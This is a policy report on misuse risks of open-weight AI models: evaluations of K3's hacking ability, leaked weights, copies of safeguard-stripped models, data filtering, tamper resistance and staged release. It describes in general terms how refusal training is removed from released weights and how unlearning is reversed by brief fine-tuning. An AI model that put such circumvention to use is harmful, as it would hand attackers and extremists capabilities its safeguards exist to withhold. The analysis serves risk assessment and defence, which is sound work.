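One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The evaluators estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

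K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models had completed it in six and seven of ten. One success is weak evidence, but if K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That is close to the best hosted models' success rate on a single attempt.

Real attackers can't count on ten attempts without consequences. Nobody was defending the simulated network, K3 wasn't penalized for moves that would have set off an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a path through the network. The evaluators also gave K3 its initial access. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access and told it to.

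The other test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading hosted models achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 achieved it for none. A single overall figure for the lag can hide a difference like this. Raschka's index, for example, put K3 only 95 days behind at release.

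These results measure hacking ability. They contain no evidence that extremists used K3 and don't show how it would perform on propaganda, attack planning or biology.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software during the tests. If ordinary customers met as little resistance, someone who wanted help with hacking could have got it from the hosted version on 16 July without a jailbreak. In that case, the release of the weights 11 days later would have saved that person no time, but it did let anyone with the hardware keep the model and use it without Moonshot's knowledge. According to TechInformed, Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence, but a licence does little to deter someone already planning a crime.

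### A leak of a leading model

If someone leaked the weights of the best hosted model, people could remove its safeguards and run it without waiting for an open-weight developer to catch up.

The joint assessment gives an idea of what a leak would mean for hacking. The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the results are closer to what a thief with the weights could get than to what a paying customer gets. On the simulated network, a leak in July would have meant that the best freely available model reached about step 28 instead of step 17. It would also have made the most serious kind of browser attack possible for about half of the 41 flaws.

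If released models trail hosted ones by three to seven months, they would match the leaked model after about that long, so the leak would make the same general ability available that much sooner. The effect could last longer if the company had never offered the stolen model to customers, or if developers of open-weight models had chosen to leave out one of its dangerous abilities.

An extremist would benefit from stolen weights only if they reached him and he could run them. The thief might keep them private. A government, for example, would lose its advantage by posting a stolen leading model online. The LLaMA leak spread quickly partly because the smallest version ran on ordinary computers, but K3 needs at least 20 data-centre graphics cards, and a leading hosted model might need as many or more. Commercial hosting companies sold access to K3 on the day of its release, but they would take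 a serious legal risk by selling access to stolen weights.

### Why nobody can take a model back

Even if a site deletes every altered version of a model, users keep the files they have downloaded, and if the original is still available, someone can strip its safeguards again.

10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each stripped model. These copies make removal even harder because they remain online after the original is taken down. They are posted under separate accounts, in several file formats and on more than one site.

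The number of copies per model varies widely around the average. One prolific producer's models have more than nine copies each, while other models average just under two, so the most popular models are the hardest to remove.

Suppose a site has an 80% chance of finding and deleting each posting of a model. If there are three postings, there is a 49% chance that at least one survives, which is enough for the copying to start again. With ten postings, the chance is 89%. The 80% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each posting is found independently. In reality, a search that finds one copy may find others with similar names.

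One account that had made 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, had disappeared from the site along with its models by the time 10a Labs wrote its report. Anyone who depended on that account would have needed another source, but 10a Labs doesn't record how many of the 936 models were still available from other people.

Copying also keeps old models in use. When a hosted provider retires a model, sometimes within a year or two, people can no longer exploit its weaknesses. A copy of a 2024 model with its safeguards removed still works as it did. It will fall further behind new hosted models each year, but it will write a recruitment leaflet just as well in 2030.

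### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's safeguards gives it no new knowledge, so developers can limit what the altered copy offers by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens (about 225 million words) of relevant text, and they did no worse on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in a request.

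Someone who wants to undo this kind of filtering has to collect the missing material and pay for a long training run, which is a much greater obstacle than refusal training. But a user who already has a key scientific paper can give it to the model and ask for an explanation. The study's models were also small, and developers train the largest models on so much text that, as Bengio and colleagues note, they can't be sure of finding every harmful passage.

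Filtering a new model does nothing about those already published. Several open-weight models score well above human experts on a test of practical knowledge about pathogens, and their weights will stay in circulation. Filtering can hold back the next increase in ability, but only if every leading developer does it, because extremists who need the material can use any leading model that isn't filtered.

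Hacking is harder to filter than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has much of the capability needed to attack it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to partly cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The older K3 had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 points the unfiltered one had gained over K3, or 83%.

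Moonshot also seems to have made the cut late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were never trained on the filtered material. K3.1 Pro may still have learned a good deal about hacking from its original training. A skilled team might recover some of the lost ability with further training, though Moonshot's figures don't show how much work that would take. Even with the cut, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the British institute's three new networks.

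Propaganda doesn't depend on dangerous facts that a developer could leave out of the training data. A racist leaflet needs fluent language and some familiarity with prejudice, which a model picks up from history books, news reports and novels. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering training data works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. Removing manifestos and extremist forums might make a model less convincing at imitating a particular movement, but a propagandist can paste a few samples into his request, as the researchers who tested GPT-3 did in 2020. The same filtering could also make the model worse at recognising extremist writing, which moderators need it to do.

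Planning a conventional attack also draws mostly on ordinary knowledge. A model needs to know about timetables, crowds and buildings to be useful to a traveller or an event organiser. Filtering could remove detailed instructions for explosives, but not the general knowledge a plotter uses to choose a place and time.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also train a model so that later attempts to change its weights either fail or damage the model. Some try to make it "unlearn" a dangerous subject after training, while others alter how it represents a concept such as violence. Either approach would be much cheaper than filtering the training data, because the developer wouldn't have to retrain the model from scratch.

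So far the results are poor. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that researchers had reversed unlearning by fine-tuning models on fewer than 100 examples. People who can fine-tune a model can often undo changes to its concepts as well. The unlearned knowledge apparently stays in the weights in some form, and a little training brings it back. The knowledge was never in the *Deep Ignorance* models, which probably explains why training on hundreds of millions of words wasn't enough to restore it.

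Newer models only sometimes resist the established ways of removing refusals better than older ones do. Removing refusals usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly, although a clumsy alteration can seriously damage it.

A method that only slows alteration has to be very strong to matter, because once one person succeeds, everyone else can download the result. Raising the work from one hour to 100 would defeat most hobbyists, but a determined expert would still finish in two and a half weeks of full-time work. That delay is small compared with the several months by which released models trail hosted ones. Resistance would matter more if it raised the cost beyond what any volunteer would pay, since few people would spend a million dollars on a model they intended to give away.

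Making released models harder to alter also hinders legitimate users. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes changes its weights in much the same way as someone removing its refusals. A developer would have to block the removal of refusals while still allowing fine-tuning like the hospital's, and people removing refusals have a strong reason to disguise what they are doing.

Making models resistant to alteration would help least against propaganda. Even if every model released from 2027 onwards were impossible to alter, a propagandist could use one stripped of its safeguards in 2026. He could also try asking a new model for harmless-looking pieces, such as a translation or a slogan about loyalty, and combine them himself. The restriction would be a greater obstacle to someone who wanted a chatbot devoted to one ideology, because he would need to train the model on the movement's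 writings, though he could also use an older model.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer that offers a model through hosted access before publishing the weights can see how people misuse it. During that time, the developer can still repair or withdraw the model. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after hosted access began for K3 and 12 days after for K3.1 Pro.

The 11 days between K3's hosted release and the publication of its weights left little time for outside testing or a response. The British and American evaluators published their results only a week after hosted access opened, but they described the work as preliminary and based K3's overall hacking score on a single set of tests. Moonshot then had four days to respond before it published the weights on schedule. A staged release gives outsiders time to find a problem, but it prevents harm only if the developer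 is willing to delay or change the release when they find one.

A longer lag between hosted and released models gives defenders more time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute regards the lag as time for organisations to find and repair their own weaknesses using the best hosted models. The Firefox attacks show that a published repair can reveal where the flaw is, so defenders gain only if the repair reaches users quickly. In biology, defenders could use the time to improve checks on DNA orders. In both cases, somebody has to know which ability is coming and have a defence worth preparing.

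Withholding the weights has a stronger effect, but one company can't do much alone. If Moonshot had never published K3.1 Pro, the best remaining open-weight model on 3 December would have been at least as good as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. Moonshot's decision would have lengthened the lag by at most 84 days, and only until another developer matched K3.1 Pro. If all the leading developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day every day. The public would also lose new models that it can run privately, adapt and study, and that no provider can change or retire.

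A developer can also withhold selectively, either by publishing a small model and keeping the largest one hosted, or by removing a worrying ability before publishing. For example, it could publish a model that translates well but lacks expertise in virology. This approach is best suited to the risk of mass-casualty weapons, because the dangerous ability is narrow and may appear only in the strongest models.

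None of these delays would affect a propagandist much. Platforms could use a few weeks of hosted access to learn to recognize a new model's writing, but extremists can edit the text or switch models. The main exception is a movement that recruits in a language older models handle badly. It might have to wait for the next release, or use a hosted model and risk being noticed by the provider.
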